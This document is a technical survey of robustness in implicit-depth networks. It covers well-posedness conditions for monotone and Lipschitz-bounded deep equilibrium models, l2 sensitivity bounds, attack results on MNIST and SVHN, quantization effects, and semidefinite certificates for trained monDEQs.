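# Adversarial and certified robustness of implicit-depth networks: monotone and generic deep equilibrium models under l2 and l-infinity perturbations

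## Implicit-depth networks and how their robustness is measured

An implicit-depth network is a neural network whose internal features are the solution of an equation. An ordinary, or explicit, network passes its input through a fixed sequence of layers, each of which multiplies by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant and applies a simple nonlinear function. An implicit-depth network instead has a single layer and searches for feature values that this layer leaves unchanged. *Deep Equilibrium Models* (Bai, Kolter and Koltun, 2019) proposed the best-known family, the deep equilibrium model (DEQ), for language modeling. Later versions classify images.

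An adversary can often change an image classifier's predicted label by altering the pixels very slightly. Monotone DEQs have a mathematical guarantee that their equation has exactly one solution for every input. Whether this guarantee protects against such attacks depends on what it covers and on how robustness is measured.

### From a stack of layers to a fixed point

The plainest DEQ has the equation

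z = ReLU(Wz + Ux + b), with output Cz + c.

Here x is the input, such as the pixel values of an image, and z is the vector of hidden features. W, U and C are matrices of learned weights, b and c are learned constants, and ReLU replaces every negative entry with zero. The entries of Cz + c are scores for the possible classes, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Because z appears on both sides of the equation, the features feed back into themselves through W. A z that satisfies the equation is called a fixed point, or equilibrium.

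In the 2022 lecture *Deep neural networks via monotone operators*, Kolter reaches this equation from an explicit network by giving every layer the same weights and feeding the input x into every layer instead of only the first. Depth is then the number of times the network applies the same map. Bai and colleagues had noticed that in such weight-tied networks each further layer changes the features less than the one before, until they settle. They observed this in certain architectures and did not prove that it always happens. A DEQ computes the settled value directly, as if the network were infinitely deep.

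The simplest solver starts at z = 0 and applies the layer repeatedly. Running K iterations is equivalent to a pass through a weight-tied network, whose depth *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) gives as K times the number of layers inside the repeated map. Plain repetition is often slow, so most implementations look for a root of the residual f(z, x) - z, where f is the layer. Bai and colleagues used Broyden's method, which corrects each guess using a running estimate of the inverse of the Jacobian (the matrix of partial derivatives). The solver stops when the residual falls below a tolerance or it reaches the iteration limit. Anderson acceleration, a common alternative, mixes several recent evaluations of the layer, using weights that minimize the mixed residual.

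Training needs derivatives of the loss, and backpropagating through every solver step would mean storing every step. The implicit function theorem avoids this. Let D be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron whose ReLU is active at the solution and a 0 for each inactive one. Differentiating both sides of the equation with respect to x gives

dz/dx = D(W dz/dx + U), and therefore dz/dx = (I - DW)^(-1) D U.

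The gradient formula depends only on the solution, not on the steps the solver took to reach it. Memory use therefore does not grow with the number of iterations, and Bai and colleagues measured memory savings of up to 88% on language models. Computing the inverse in the formula requires too much computation for large networks, so software solves the corresponding linear system by iteration as well. A DEQ therefore solves two fixed-point problems, one for the features and one for the gradient, and in practice both solutions are approximate. In *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models*, McCallum, Arora and Foster (2025) trace much of the instability in DEQ training to these approximate gradients. An adversary needs the same derivative to choose which pixels to change, so attacks also rely on approximate gradients.

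### When the equation has one solution

El Ghaoui, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Deep Learning*, call a weight matrix well-posed for an activation function if the fixed-point equation has exactly one solution whatever constant vector one adds inside the activation. One solution for every input follows at once. A single neuron is enough to see how this can fail. Take

z = ReLU(wz + c),

where c now stands for the whole contribution of the input and the bias, not for the constant in the output. There are two kinds of candidate. The value z = 0 is a solution when c is zero or negative. A positive z must satisfy z = wz + c, which means z = c/(1 - w), and this counts only if it really is positive. Going through the signs gives the full list:

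| | c negative | c = 0 | c positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| w below 1 | z = 0 | z = 0 | z = c/(1 - w) |
| w = 1 | z = 0 | every z from 0 upward | none |
| w above 1 | z = 0 and z = c/(1 - w) | z = 0 | none |

For w below 1 there is one solution, max(0, c/(1 - w)). For w above 1 there are two solutions when c is negative and none when c is positive. With w = 2 and c = -0.01, the solutions are 0 and 0.01. Moving c to +0.01, a change small enough that an adversary is allowed to make it through the input, removes both.

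Borisevich (2026), in *Certified Inference and Training for Deep Equilibrium Networks*, points out that when the equation has several solutions, the relation between input and output is not a function unless a rule selects one of them. Without such a rule, an attack or certificate applies to the equation together with a particular solver, starting point and stopping rule.

Even when the neuron has only one solution, a solver may fail to find it. With w = -2 and c = 3, the only solution is z = 1, but plain iteration from 0 alternates between 3 and 0 forever. Moving only a quarter of the way to the new value at each step fixes this, giving 0.75, 0.94 and so on toward 1. A neuron with only one solution can also be very sensitive to its input. At w = 0.99 the neuron is well-posed, but a small increase in a positive c raises z by a hundred times as much.

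### The monotone parameterization

Winston and Kolter (2020), in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks*, extended the condition "w below 1" from one neuron to a weight matrix W. Their monotone DEQ, or monDEQ, requires v'(I - W)v to be at least m times the squared length of v for every vector v, where the prime means transpose and m is a positive number called the monotonicity parameter. For one neuron, this reduces to w ≤ 1 - m. They proved that the condition guarantees exactly one solution for ReLU and many other common activations.

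Checking the condition once would not be enough. According to Kolter, typical random initializations satisfy it and training soon breaks it. The monDEQ therefore builds it into the weights:

W = (1 - m)I - A'A + B - B'.

The training algorithm adjusts A and B, which can be any square matrices. The proof that W always qualifies takes two lines:

I - W = mI + A'A - B + B', and B and B' cancel in the symmetric part, leaving mI + A'A. This is at least mI because v'A'Av = ||Av||² is never negative.

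Conversely, the formula can produce every matrix that meets the condition for a given m, which the designer fixes in advance. Winston and Kolter used m = 1 throughout and found that accuracy was insensitive to values between 0.01 and 1, though smaller values slowed the solver.

Monotonicity also guarantees that the matrix I - DW is invertible, so the gradient always exists, and it allows the use of solvers that provably converge. One is the damped iteration that worked for the neuron with w = -2, which converges if the step is small enough relative to m and the norm of I - W. The other is Peaceman-Rachford splitting, which converges for any positive step size but requires inverting a matrix that involves W. When Winston and Kolter trained standard DEQs of the same structure with Broyden's method, the models diverged within a few epochs, even with up to 300 solver iterations. Their largest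 monDEQ reached 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes.

The monDEQ condition is sufficient but not necessary for a model to be well-posed. *Lipschitz Bounded Equilibrium Networks* (Revay, Wang and Manchester, 2020) gives a weaker condition that allows a separate positive weight for each neuron and still ensures a unique solution.

### What generic models do instead

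Most DEQs in use are generic. The layer f is a transformer block or a stack of convolutions, and its construction does not guarantee that a solution exists, that it is unique, or that the solver will find it. Designers rely instead on normalization layers, careful initialization and a cap on the number of iterations. Bai, Koltun and Kolter (2021) showed in *Stabilizing Equilibrium Models by Jacobian Regularization* that this approach is fragile. During training, the solver needed more and more steps to reach the same tolerance, and moving a normalization layer within the block could make a language model diverge.

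Their remedy, Jacobian regularization, adds a term to the training loss that penalizes an estimate of the sum of squared entries in the Jacobian of f with respect to z, taken at the point the solver returned. The square root of that sum, the Frobenius norm, is never smaller than the largest absolute eigenvalue. If that eigenvalue is below 1, plain iteration converges from any start close enough to the solution. Multiplying the Jacobian by one random vector gives a good enough estimate, so the penalty adds little computation.

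The penalty helps considerably in practice. On CIFAR-10, a multiscale DEQ, which works on several image resolutions at once, scored 93.6% with 17 evaluations of its layer and 89.1% when stopped after 6. The penalty raised the score after 6 evaluations to 93.1%. The drop without it shows that a generic DEQ's predictions can depend on when its solver stops, so the stopping rule is part of the classifier.

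However, the penalty provides no guarantee. Training balances it against the classification loss, so the norm need not fall below any threshold, and a small value describes only the neighborhood of one computed point for one training input. In the single-neuron example with w = 2 and c = -1, a solver started at 0 stays there. The ReLU is inactive, so the derivative is 0 and the penalty takes its best possible value. Yet z = 1 is also a solution, and with the same w and c = 1 there is none. Bai and colleagues concede that their method "does not fundamentally solve the growing instability problem".

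A generic architecture can be given a unique solution by making f a contraction, a map that shrinks the distance between any two values of z by at least a fixed factor. *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (Sato and Iiduka, 2026) did this by bounding every operation in the layer. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.23% for the unmodified model to 90.47% for the most tightly constrained one. Contraction is not necessary for uniqueness, since the neuron with w = -2 has a unique solution but is not a contraction. The monotone condition is less strict in this respect, but Kolter says that monDEQs perform worse in practice than normal DEQs, and he values them mainly as a setting for theory.

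### Balls, attacks and certificates

Robustness is measured against a fixed set of inputs that an adversary may substitute for the original input x. This set is usually a ball around x, which contains every input x' whose distance from x is at most a perturbation radius epsilon. In the l2 norm, the distance is the Euclidean length of x' - x, the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. In the l-infinity norm, it is the largest change to any single pixel. The l2 norm limits the total change, which the adversary can concentrate in a few pixels, while the l-infinity norm lets the adversary change every pixel at once by up to epsilon.

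The l2 and l-infinity radii are not interchangeable. Images in MNIST, a small benchmark of handwritten digits common in this field, have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so changing every pixel by epsilon gives an l2 distance of 28 times epsilon. A proof of safety within l2 radius 1 therefore covers an l-infinity ball of radius only about 0.036, and for the same l2 radius this ball shrinks as the number of pixels grows.

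An adversarial example is a point in the ball that the network misclassifies although it classifies x correctly. An attack searches for such a point. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly moves the input in a direction that raises the loss and projects it back whenever it leaves the ball. A certificate is a proof that no adversarial example exists in the ball.

Robustness evaluations try to determine the true robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly at every point of their balls. Each ball contains infinitely many points, so nobody can check them one by one. Attacks give an upper bound called the empirical robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs still classified correctly under attack. This can exceed the true robust accuracy because a poor search may miss points that the network misclassifies. Certified accuracy, the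 share of inputs proven robust, is a lower bound, since a crude proof method may fail on inputs that are in fact robust.

Suppose a network labels 950 of 1,000 test images correctly, an attack fools it on 200 of those, and a verifier proves 600 safe. The true robust accuracy is between 60% and 75%, and the remaining 150 images have neither a counterexample nor a proof. Sensitivity can also be bounded from both sides, but the attack then gives the lower bound and the proof gives the upper bound. In *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning*, Manchester, Revay and Wang (2021) compared digit classifiers by their Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change. They used a local search for the worst perturbation to get a lower bound and theory to get an upper bound. For their own equilibrium networks the two bounds were close, so together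 they confine the constant to a narrow range.

For DEQs, both the upper bound on robust accuracy from attacks and the lower bound from certificates need extra care. An attack may fail because its approximate gradient is inaccurate. A certificate may apply to the exact solution z, while the deployed program returns the solver's final approximation. A network with higher certified accuracy than another may be more robust, or its robustness may just be easier to prove with the method used.

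Having a unique solution does not by itself make a classifier hard to fool. El Ghaoui and colleagues rewrite an ordinary feedforward ReLU network as an implicit one by stacking all its layers into a single z. The resulting W is strictly triangular, so substituting layer by layer gives exactly one solution for every input. Explicit networks are therefore all well-posed, and researchers first found adversarial examples in them. If monotone models do better, the reason has to be the margin m, which also limits how steeply z can respond to the input. The slope is at most 1/m for the single neuron, and a similar l2 bound holds for a whole monDEQ. Proofs and experiments are needed to show how much this limit helps at the radii people actually test, and whether any of it carries over to the l-infinity norm.

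## What has been proved about well-posedness and l2 sensitivity

Pabbaraju, Winston and Kolter (2021) proved in *Estimating Lipschitz Constants of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models* that the map from a monDEQ's input to its features z has an l2 Lipschitz constant of at most ||U||/m. Here ||U|| is the spectral norm of the input matrix U, the largest factor by which U can lengthen a vector.

### Deriving the bound

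If two inputs differ by Δx and their solutions differ by Δz, then the values entering the ReLUs differ by Δv = WΔz + UΔx.

ReLU never reverses a change and never enlarges one. For each neuron, the change in output therefore lies between zero and the change in input, so its square is at most the product of the two changes. Adding this up over all neurons gives

||Δz||² ≤ Δz'Δv = Δz'WΔz + Δz'UΔx.

Mathematicians call this property of ReLU firm nonexpansiveness. Moving the W term to the left gives

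Δz'(I - W)Δz ≤ Δz'UΔx.

By the monotone condition, the left side is at least m||Δz||². The right side is at most ||Δz|| ||U|| ||Δx||, because the inner product of two vectors never exceeds the product of their lengths. Dividing by m||Δz|| leaves

||Δz|| ≤ (||U||/m) ||Δx||.

If the two inputs are equal, then Δx = 0 and therefore Δz = 0, so the same argument proves that each input has at most one solution. The class scores Cz + c have a Lipschitz constant of at most ||C|| ||U||/m.

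The result contains neither the norm of W nor a measure of depth. The simplest bound for an explicit network multiplies the spectral norms of its layers, so ten layers of norm 2 give a bound of 1,024 even if the network is far less sensitive. Pabbaraju et al. found that their bounds were small compared with those for similar standard networks.

The bound can still be loose. Equality requires the input change to lie in the direction that U stretches most, and the resulting Δz to lie in the direction where I - W is weakest. Consider two neurons that do not interact:

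z1 = ReLU(x1) and z2 = ReLU(-9 z2 + 10 x2).

Both neurons have slope 1 when active, since the second equation then simplifies to z2 = x2. But the bound is 10, because the first neuron makes m equal to 1 and the second makes ||U|| equal to 10. On trained networks, *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification* (2021) reports consistently tighter bounds from semidefinite programming.

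### Why a large m does not make a network robust

A Lipschitz constant gives a certified radius only when combined with the margin g, the top score's lead over the runner-up. If the scores have Lipschitz constant L, an input change of l2 length r alters the difference between any two scores by at most √2 L r, so the predicted label cannot change within radius g/(√2 L). With L = 2 and g = 3, that radius is 1.06.

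Dividing the output weights C and constants c by 100 divides both the Lipschitz constant L and every lead by 100, so the predictions and safe radii stay the same. A small L therefore helps only if the leads stay large.

The parameter m is even less informative alone. When the single neuron z = ReLU(wz + ux) is active, its slope is u/(1 - w). An ordinary neuron has w = 0 and u = 1, so m = 1 and the slope is 1. If w = -19 and u = 20, then m = 20 but the slope is still 1. Both neurons compute ReLU(x), so they are equally robust to changes in x.

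The same rescaling works for a whole ReLU network. A vector z solves the fixed-point equation exactly when, for every neuron, the corresponding entries of z and (I - W)z - Ux - b are both nonnegative and at least one of them is zero. Multiplying I - W, U and b by 20 does not change whether these conditions hold, so the network computes the same function, but m and ||U|| are both 20 times larger.

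Fixing a large m before training thus gives a known bound but not necessarily a small one, because training can enlarge U to compensate. A large m may still help if weight penalties or the optimizer keep U small. Kolter presents the bound as a way to build more robust networks, which requires the designer to control the product ||C|| ||U||/m along with the leads.

### A unique solution with unlimited slope

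In the monDEQ, W is the same for every input, so one m covers all of them. More general DEQs let the input change how the features feed back into themselves, and then uniqueness no longer implies any overall limit on sensitivity. For x between 0 and 1, the equation

z = (1 - x)z + 1

has exactly one solution, z = 1/x. Its slope is -1/x², which has size 100 at x = 0.1 and 10,000 at x = 0.01. Moving the input from 0.02 to 0.01 takes z from 50 to 100. The layer itself looks harmless: for each fixed x it is a contraction in z, and plain iteration converges from any start. The trouble is that the contraction factor, 1 - x, approaches 1 as x approaches 0.

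Limiting the number of solver iterations hides some of this steepness. After t iterations from zero, the computed value is 1 + (1 - x) + ... + (1 - x)^(t-1), whose slope is at most t(t - 1)/2 in absolute value. After ten iterations this bound is 45, so an attack on the truncated solver would face a much flatter function than the exact solution.

If the plain ReLU equation with a fixed W is well-posed, it has a finite Lipschitz constant. Its slope is (I - DW)^(-1) D U, and D, the matrix recording which neurons are active, can take only finitely many values. But uniqueness does not limit the size of the constant. In the single-neuron example, choosing w close enough to 1 makes the slope arbitrarily large.

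In *Expressive Power of Implicit Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025) use a slightly more general version of the 1/x equation to introduce an exact result on what implicit models can represent. They consider layers that are Lipschitz in x for fixed z, with a constant that grows at most linearly with the size of z, and that are contractions in z for fixed x. The contraction factor may vary continuously with x and come arbitrarily close to 1.

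On a bounded set of inputs, the fixed points of such layers can represent exactly the locally Lipschitz functions. A function is locally Lipschitz if each input has a neighborhood on which the function has a finite Lipschitz constant. For example, 1/x is locally Lipschitz on (0, 1], although no single constant works for the whole interval.

Liu's team argues, contrary to the monDEQ approach, that a uniform Lipschitz bound discards the main advantage of implicit models, which is that a simple layer can represent steep functions. They accept that such a bound improves robustness. But their case studies include image reconstruction and scientific computing, where the correct answer sometimes changes sharply with the input. In their view, this sensitivity is part of the task, and any accurate model must reproduce it.

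The argument is weaker for image classifiers. A digit normally keeps its label under small pixel changes, so a good classifier needs little slope near typical images and can switch labels elsewhere. A uniform bound may still reduce accuracy if some images with different labels lie close together.

Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026), in *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory*, use the expressivity result to design DEQs whose weights depend on the input. These models are locally Lipschitz by construction, with an explicit local Lipschitz bound, and reach competitive accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10. A certificate for such a model must use a bound that holds throughout the perturbation ball, because the local bound at the original image may be smaller than at nearby points.

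Sato and Iiduka also designed their Lipschitz multiscale DEQ to be contractive in z. Their normalization subtracts the mean but omits the usual division by the standard deviation, which can be close to zero. They also cap the spectral norms of the convolutions and replace each residual sum with a weighted average. These changes made the model up to 4.75 times faster on CIFAR-10, but less accurate.

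"Lipschitz" in the model's name refers to changes in z, not in the image x. If the layer has Lipschitz constant r < 1 in z and K in x, then ||Δz|| ≤ r||Δz|| + K||Δx||, so the solution has Lipschitz constant at most K/(1 - r) in x. Sato and Iiduka control r but leave input processing out of their calculation, so their contraction guarantee alone gives no numerical bound on sensitivity to pixels. They claim benefits in convergence, speed and an adjustable trade-off with accuracy, but no measured gain in adversarial robustness.

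### Prescribing the bound directly

*Lipschitz Bounded Equilibrium Networks* instead lets the designer choose an upper bound γ on the Lipschitz constant of the whole classifier before training. Every network the training algorithm can reach then satisfies ||Δy|| ≤ γ||Δx||, where Δx is a change in the input and Δy is the resulting change in the class scores. Revay, Wang and Manchester call such a model an LBEN.

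Their condition uses a diagonal matrix Λ with one positive weight per neuron. It requires the matrix

2Λ - ΛW - W'Λ - (1/γ)(C'C + ΛUU'Λ)

to be positive definite, meaning that v'Mv is positive for this matrix M and every nonzero v. The proof again starts from ReLU's firm nonexpansiveness, now with each neuron's inequality multiplied by its weight:

0 ≤ 2Δz'Λ(Δv - Δz) = -Δz'(2Λ - ΛW - W'Λ)Δz + 2Δz'ΛUΔx.

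The condition makes the first term on the right at most -(1/γ)(||CΔz||² + ||U'ΛΔz||²). The last term is at most (1/γ)||U'ΛΔz||² + γ||Δx||², since twice a product never exceeds the sum of the squares. The terms with U'ΛΔz cancel, and because CΔz = Δy, this leaves ||Δy||² ≤ γ²||Δx||².

To keep the condition true throughout training, Revay's team wrote W in terms of freely adjustable matrices, much as Winston and Kolter had done:

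W = I - Λ^(-1)[(1/2γ)(C'C + ΛUU'Λ) + V'V + eI + S].

V can be any square matrix, S can be any matrix with S' = -S, and e is a small positive constant. When C or U grows, the terms divided by γ also grow and reduce W, which offsets the extra sensitivity. Training also adjusts the entries of Λ. An epoch on MNIST took 14.8 seconds for an LBEN with γ = 5 and 14.4 seconds for a monDEQ. In earlier work, enforcing Lipschitz bounds on explicit networks with semidefinite programs made training almost 50 times slower.

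Dropping the γ terms leaves the weaker condition for well-posedness, which requires 2Λ - ΛW - W'Λ to be positive definite for some Λ. This condition guarantees a unique solution and a finite Lipschitz constant of unspecified size. Setting Λ to the identity gives the monDEQ condition. Havens, Araujo and colleagues showed that several explicit Lipschitz layers are also special cases of the LBEN.

The neuron weights can greatly change the bound. In the example with two separate neurons, if the output is the features themselves, weights of 1 and 0.1 satisfy the full condition for every γ above 1. The bound ||U||/m was 10, and the true constant is 1.

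For ReLU networks, however, the weaker well-posedness condition allows more weight matrices without adding new functions. Multiplying each neuron's row of I - W, U and b by its weight in Λ leaves the solutions unchanged, for the same reason that multiplying everything by 20 did, and the rescaled network satisfies the monotone condition. The LBEN gives these networks a sharper way to calculate sensitivity and a way to set it in advance.

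### What happened under attack

Revay's team trained fully connected models on MNIST and attacked them with a fast gradient method, which takes a single step along the gradient of the loss. They also searched for the steepest change in each model's output, and the steepest they found is a lower bound on that model's Lipschitz constant. The generic DEQ in the comparison has the same form but no condition on W.

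| Model | Steepest slope found | Error, no attack | Error, l2 radius 5 | Error, l2 radius 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic DEQ | 239 | 2.08% | 48.75% | 77.9% |
| monDEQ | 7.75 | 2.04% | 55.8% | 88.6% |
| LBEN, no fixed γ | 9.8 | 2.03% | 56.0% | 82% |
| LBEN, γ = 5 | 2.912 | 1.81% | 46.4% | 95.4% |
| LBEN, γ = 1 | 0.865 | 2.36% | 19.4% | 85.5% |
| LBEN, γ = 0.4 | 0.372 | 4.44% | 16.1% | 65.0% |
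| LBEN, γ = 0.2 | 0.184 | 7.41% | 14.4% | 42.6% |

At radius 5, which equals a change of 0.18 to every pixel, the error fell from 55.8% for the monDEQ to 19.4% for the LBEN with γ prescribed as 1, while the error on clean images rose by only about a third of a percentage point. Smaller values of γ made the LBEN more robust but reduced its clean accuracy by increasing amounts. Explicit networks trained with a Lipschitz-based penalty had errors between 59.4% and 78.4% at radius 5, higher than any of the equilibrium models.

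The monDEQ row gives little support to the idea that monotonicity alone protects a classifier. The monDEQ's steepest observed slope was about 30 times smaller than the generic DEQ's, yet the attack fooled the monDEQ more often at both radii. The generic model's steepest regions may lie far from the test images, or its gradients may have given the one-step attack poor search directions. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. A stronger attack such as PGD could raise any of the error rates, and by different amounts.

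For γ of 1 or less, the steepest slope found was between 86% and 93% of the prescribed limit, so these bounds are nearly tight. With γ = 0.2, a label is provably safe at radius 5 only if its score exceeds every other label's by more than √2 × 0.2 × 5, or about 1.4. The published results give the error under attack but not the share of images with that margin, so they do not show how many images are certified.

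On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, a convolutional LBEN with γ = 2 had a clean error of 22.75%, against 19.5% for a convolutional monDEQ. Under attack, the LBEN had the lower error, at 37% against 40% for radius 5 and 56% against 72% for radius 10. The steepest slope found for the LBEN was 0.8, which is 40% of the limit set by γ. Revay's team suggest the looser bound may come from the more restrictive set of neuron weights they used for convolutions.

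### When rounding erodes the margin

A guarantee calculated from the trained weights may not hold after deployment, because cheap hardware often stores quantized weights, which are rounded to only a few bits each. This rounding changes W to W + ΔW. Li, Leong and Chaffey (2026) showed in *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* that the parameter m falls by at most ||ΔW||. If ||ΔW|| is smaller than m, the quantized network is still monotone, has a unique solution and can be solved by a method that provably converges.

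Rounding also moves the solution. The rounded network's solution, call it q, satisfies the original equation with the extra constant ΔWq inside the ReLU. The argument that limited the effect of an input change now gives

||q - z|| ≤ ||ΔW|| ||q|| / m.

A similar argument bounds the error when a solver stops early. The distance between its answer and the exact solution is at most 1/m times the residual of the equation in the form that the splitting solver uses. A small m thus makes the output more sensitive to changes in the image, to rounding of the weights and to stopping the solver early.

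Li's team tested a monDEQ with 100 hidden neurons on MNIST. The model learned m during training, ending at 0.227, and reached 98.22% accuracy. With 8-bit weights, ||ΔW|| was 0.035 and accuracy was 98.24%. The theoretical bound on the change in the solution was 18% of its norm. Across tests with 6 to 16 bits, the actual change was 3 to 10 times smaller than the corresponding bound.

With 5 bits, ||ΔW|| was 1.25 times the original m of 0.227, too large for the guarantee, but the rounded matrix still had a positive m of 0.045. The solver converged in about 1,730 iterations, compared with 424 for the original model. For a given U, the smaller m makes the bound ||U||/m five times larger, so a robustness certificate based on the original m would not apply to the 5-bit network. The experiments measured convergence, accuracy and movement of the solution, but did not test adversarial images.

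With 4 bits, m fell to -0.142 and the solver did not converge within 2,000 iterations. Retraining the network with 4-bit rounding made m positive again, though only 0.006, and restored accuracy to 96.78%.

Li's team describes positive m as "both necessary and sufficient" for well-posedness. As the weaker condition of Revay's team implies, it is only sufficient. Take

z1 = ReLU(3 z2 + c1) and z2 = ReLU(c2).

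This is an ordinary two-layer network, so computing z2 and then z1 gives exactly one solution for any c1 and c2. But for v = (1, 1), the product v'(I - W)v is 2 - 3 = -1, so no positive m exists. Neuron weights of 1 and 3 satisfy the weaker condition. Therefore, if m is negative after rounding, as in the 4-bit model, the monotone guarantee no longer applies, but the network may still have a unique solution that this solver failed to find.

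## Semidefinite certificates for trained monotone networks

The bound ||U||/m is a single number for a whole network, so it must cover the steepest response to any input in any direction. Certifying one image only requires a proof that no point in the ball around that image gets a different label. *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification*, by Tong Chen, Jean-Bernard Lasserre, Victor Magron and Edouard Pauwels, showed how to obtain such proofs for monDEQs using semidefinite programs (SDPs), which are convex optimization problems over symmetric matrices with no negative eigenvalues. Before this paper, the Lipschitz bound was the only certification tool for these networks.

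### Writing the network as polynomials

The method starts from the fact that y = ReLU(x) holds exactly when

y(y - x) = 0, y ≥ x and y ≥ 0.

The equation has two solutions, y = 0 and y = x, and the inequalities select the larger one. A set is semialgebraic if polynomial equations and inequalities like these describe it.

In a monDEQ, neuron i receives the input v_i, the i-th entry of Wz + Ux + b. Its conditions are therefore

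z_i(z_i - v_i) = 0, z_i ≥ v_i and z_i ≥ 0.

Together, the conditions for all neurons are equivalent to the fixed-point equation. They contain no iterations, step sizes or stopping rules, so the certificate applies to the exact solution z. If a deployed solver's answer is a distance e from z, the difference between the scores of labels i and k changes by at most ||C_i - C_k|| e, where C_i is row i of the output matrix. The certificate also covers the solver's answer if the certified margin between the scores is larger than this bound.

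One could write the same polynomials for a plain ReLU model without the monotone condition. But if the model had no solution for any input in the ball, the certificate would hold trivially, because there would be no scores to check.

The perturbation ball is also semialgebraic. The l2 ball is defined by one inequality limiting the sum of the squared pixel changes to epsilon squared. On MNIST, the l-infinity ball is defined by 784 inequalities, one for each pixel.

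Let k be the correct label and i a wrong one. The largest lead that the wrong label can gain within the ball is

δ_i = the maximum of (C_i - C_k)z + c_i - c_k,

taken over every x in the ball and the z that belongs to it. If δ_i is negative for all nine wrong labels, the correct label has the highest score everywhere in the ball, and the network is robust at that image.

### Relaxing the problem

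Computing δ_i exactly is generally intractable, because each equation z_i(z_i - v_i) = 0 can be satisfied in two ways. Chen's team instead computed an upper bound with Shor's relaxation, a standard technique that Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang had already used to certify explicit networks.

The technique collects the number 1, the 784 pixels and the 87 hidden features of the test network in one vector p with 872 entries. The matrix P = pp' then contains every product of two entries, such as z_i² or z_i x_j. Every constraint is at most quadratic, so it becomes linear in P. P has no negative eigenvalues and has rank 1, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. Shor's relaxation keeps the eigenvalue condition and drops the rank condition, which leaves an SDP that a solver can handle efficiently at moderate sizes. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations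 for Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the same step for explicit networks.

Every pair of x and z that satisfies the original constraints also satisfies the relaxed ones, so the relaxed maximum, which Chen's team write as δ̃_i, is at least δ_i. If δ̃_i is negative, so is δ_i, and the wrong label i cannot score higher than the correct one. If δ̃_i is zero or positive, the test is inconclusive, because there may be an adversarial example or the relaxation may be too loose.

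The SDP solver can also present its bound as an algebraic identity that anyone can check. Take the one-neuron network z = ReLU(-2z + x) at x = 3 with radius 0.6. Let the correct label have score z and the wrong label a constant score of 0.5, so the wrong label's lead is 0.5 - z. The identity

z - 0.8 = (3z - x)/3 + (0.36 - (x - 3)²)/3.6 + (x - 2.4)²/3.6

holds for all x and z. On the right, the first term is nonnegative because z ≥ -2z + x, the second because x is in the ball, and the third because it is a square. Hence z is at least 0.8, the wrong label's lead is at most -0.3, and the network is robust at this input. For the MNIST network, the solver looks for a similar identity with 871 variables.

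Monotonicity also keeps the maximum of the relaxed problem finite. Summing the equations z_i(z_i - v_i) = 0 gives z'(I - W)z = z'(Ux + b), whose left side is at least m||z||². The corresponding inequality still holds without the rank condition, so the relaxed features are bounded.

In the following example, the relaxation is loose for a box but exact for an l2 ball. Suppose that three pixel changes x1, x2 and x3 each lie between -1 and 1, which defines the box. The sum x1x2 + x1x3 + x2x3 cannot fall below -1, because the three changes cannot all be opposite in sign to one another. But the relaxation treats the products as separate unknowns and lets all three equal -1/2, for a sum of -1.5. If the only limit were x1² + x2² + x3² ≤ 3, as in an l2 ball, actual pixel changes could reach that sum, for example with values of about 1.22, -1.22 and 0.

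Shor's relaxation is the first in Lasserre's sequence of increasingly tight relaxations, which add products of more and more variables and, under mild conditions, converge to the exact maximum. Chen's team used only the first because the second would need a matrix with 380,628 rows for this network.

### Three ways to certify an image

Chen's team built three "models" on this representation. In each case, the model is an optimization problem about the trained network, not another network.

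The calculation just described, called the **Robustness Model**, bounds the lead of each wrong label separately and certifies the image if all nine bounds are negative.

The **Ellipsoid Model** finds an ellipsoid ||Qf + q|| ≤ 1 that contains every vector f of ten scores the ball can produce. The solver chooses the matrix Q and the vector q to minimize the ellipsoid's volume while still proving containment. The proof writes 1 - ||Q(Cz + c) + q||² as the total of three terms: a sum of squares, nonnegative multiples of the inequalities for the ball and the ReLUs, and arbitrary multiples of the ReLU equations. This total is nonnegative for every x in the ball and its corresponding z, so the scores must lie in the ellipsoid. The model certifies the image if every wrong label scores below the correct one throughout the ellipsoid, which is easy to check because a simple formula gives each wrong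 label's largest lead over the correct one.

The appendix tightens the ellipsoid by adding constraints on pairs of neurons. These constraints encode that ReLU never reverses or enlarges the difference between two values, which is also the basis of the ||U||/m bound.

The **Lipschitz Model** bounds how steeply the scores can respond to the input. It uses the slope formula for a DEQ, C(I - DW)^(-1) D U, where the diagonal matrix D records which neurons are active. Polynomials can describe D as well. An entry d for a neuron with input v satisfies

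d(d - 1) ≤ 0, dv ≥ 0 and (d - 1)v ≥ 0,

which makes d equal to 1 for positive v and 0 for negative v. At v = 0, where ReLU has a kink, d can take any value from 0 to 1.

The matrix dz/dx has 87 × 784 = 68,208 entries, far too many for an SDP. Chen's team avoided using this matrix by working backward from the scores, much as backpropagation does. For a vector u of weights on the ten scores, they defined r = (I - W'D)^(-1) C'u. The weighted sum of the scores then changes in the input direction t at the rate t'U'Dr. This expression uses the vector r in place of the matrix dz/dx, which leaves 1,936 variables.

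| Model | What it bounds | SDPs to solve | Rows in the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Each wrong label's lead in one ball | Up to 9 per image | 1 + 784 + 87 = 872 |
| Ellipsoid | The set of score vectors from one ball | 1 per image | 872 |
| Lipschitz | The slope of the scores over a large region | 1 per norm | 1,937 |

A single bound from the Lipschitz Model can be used for any number of images, provided that the region it covers contains all their perturbation balls. A separate bound for each image might be tighter, but Chen's team recommend using the Robustness Model directly when working image by image.

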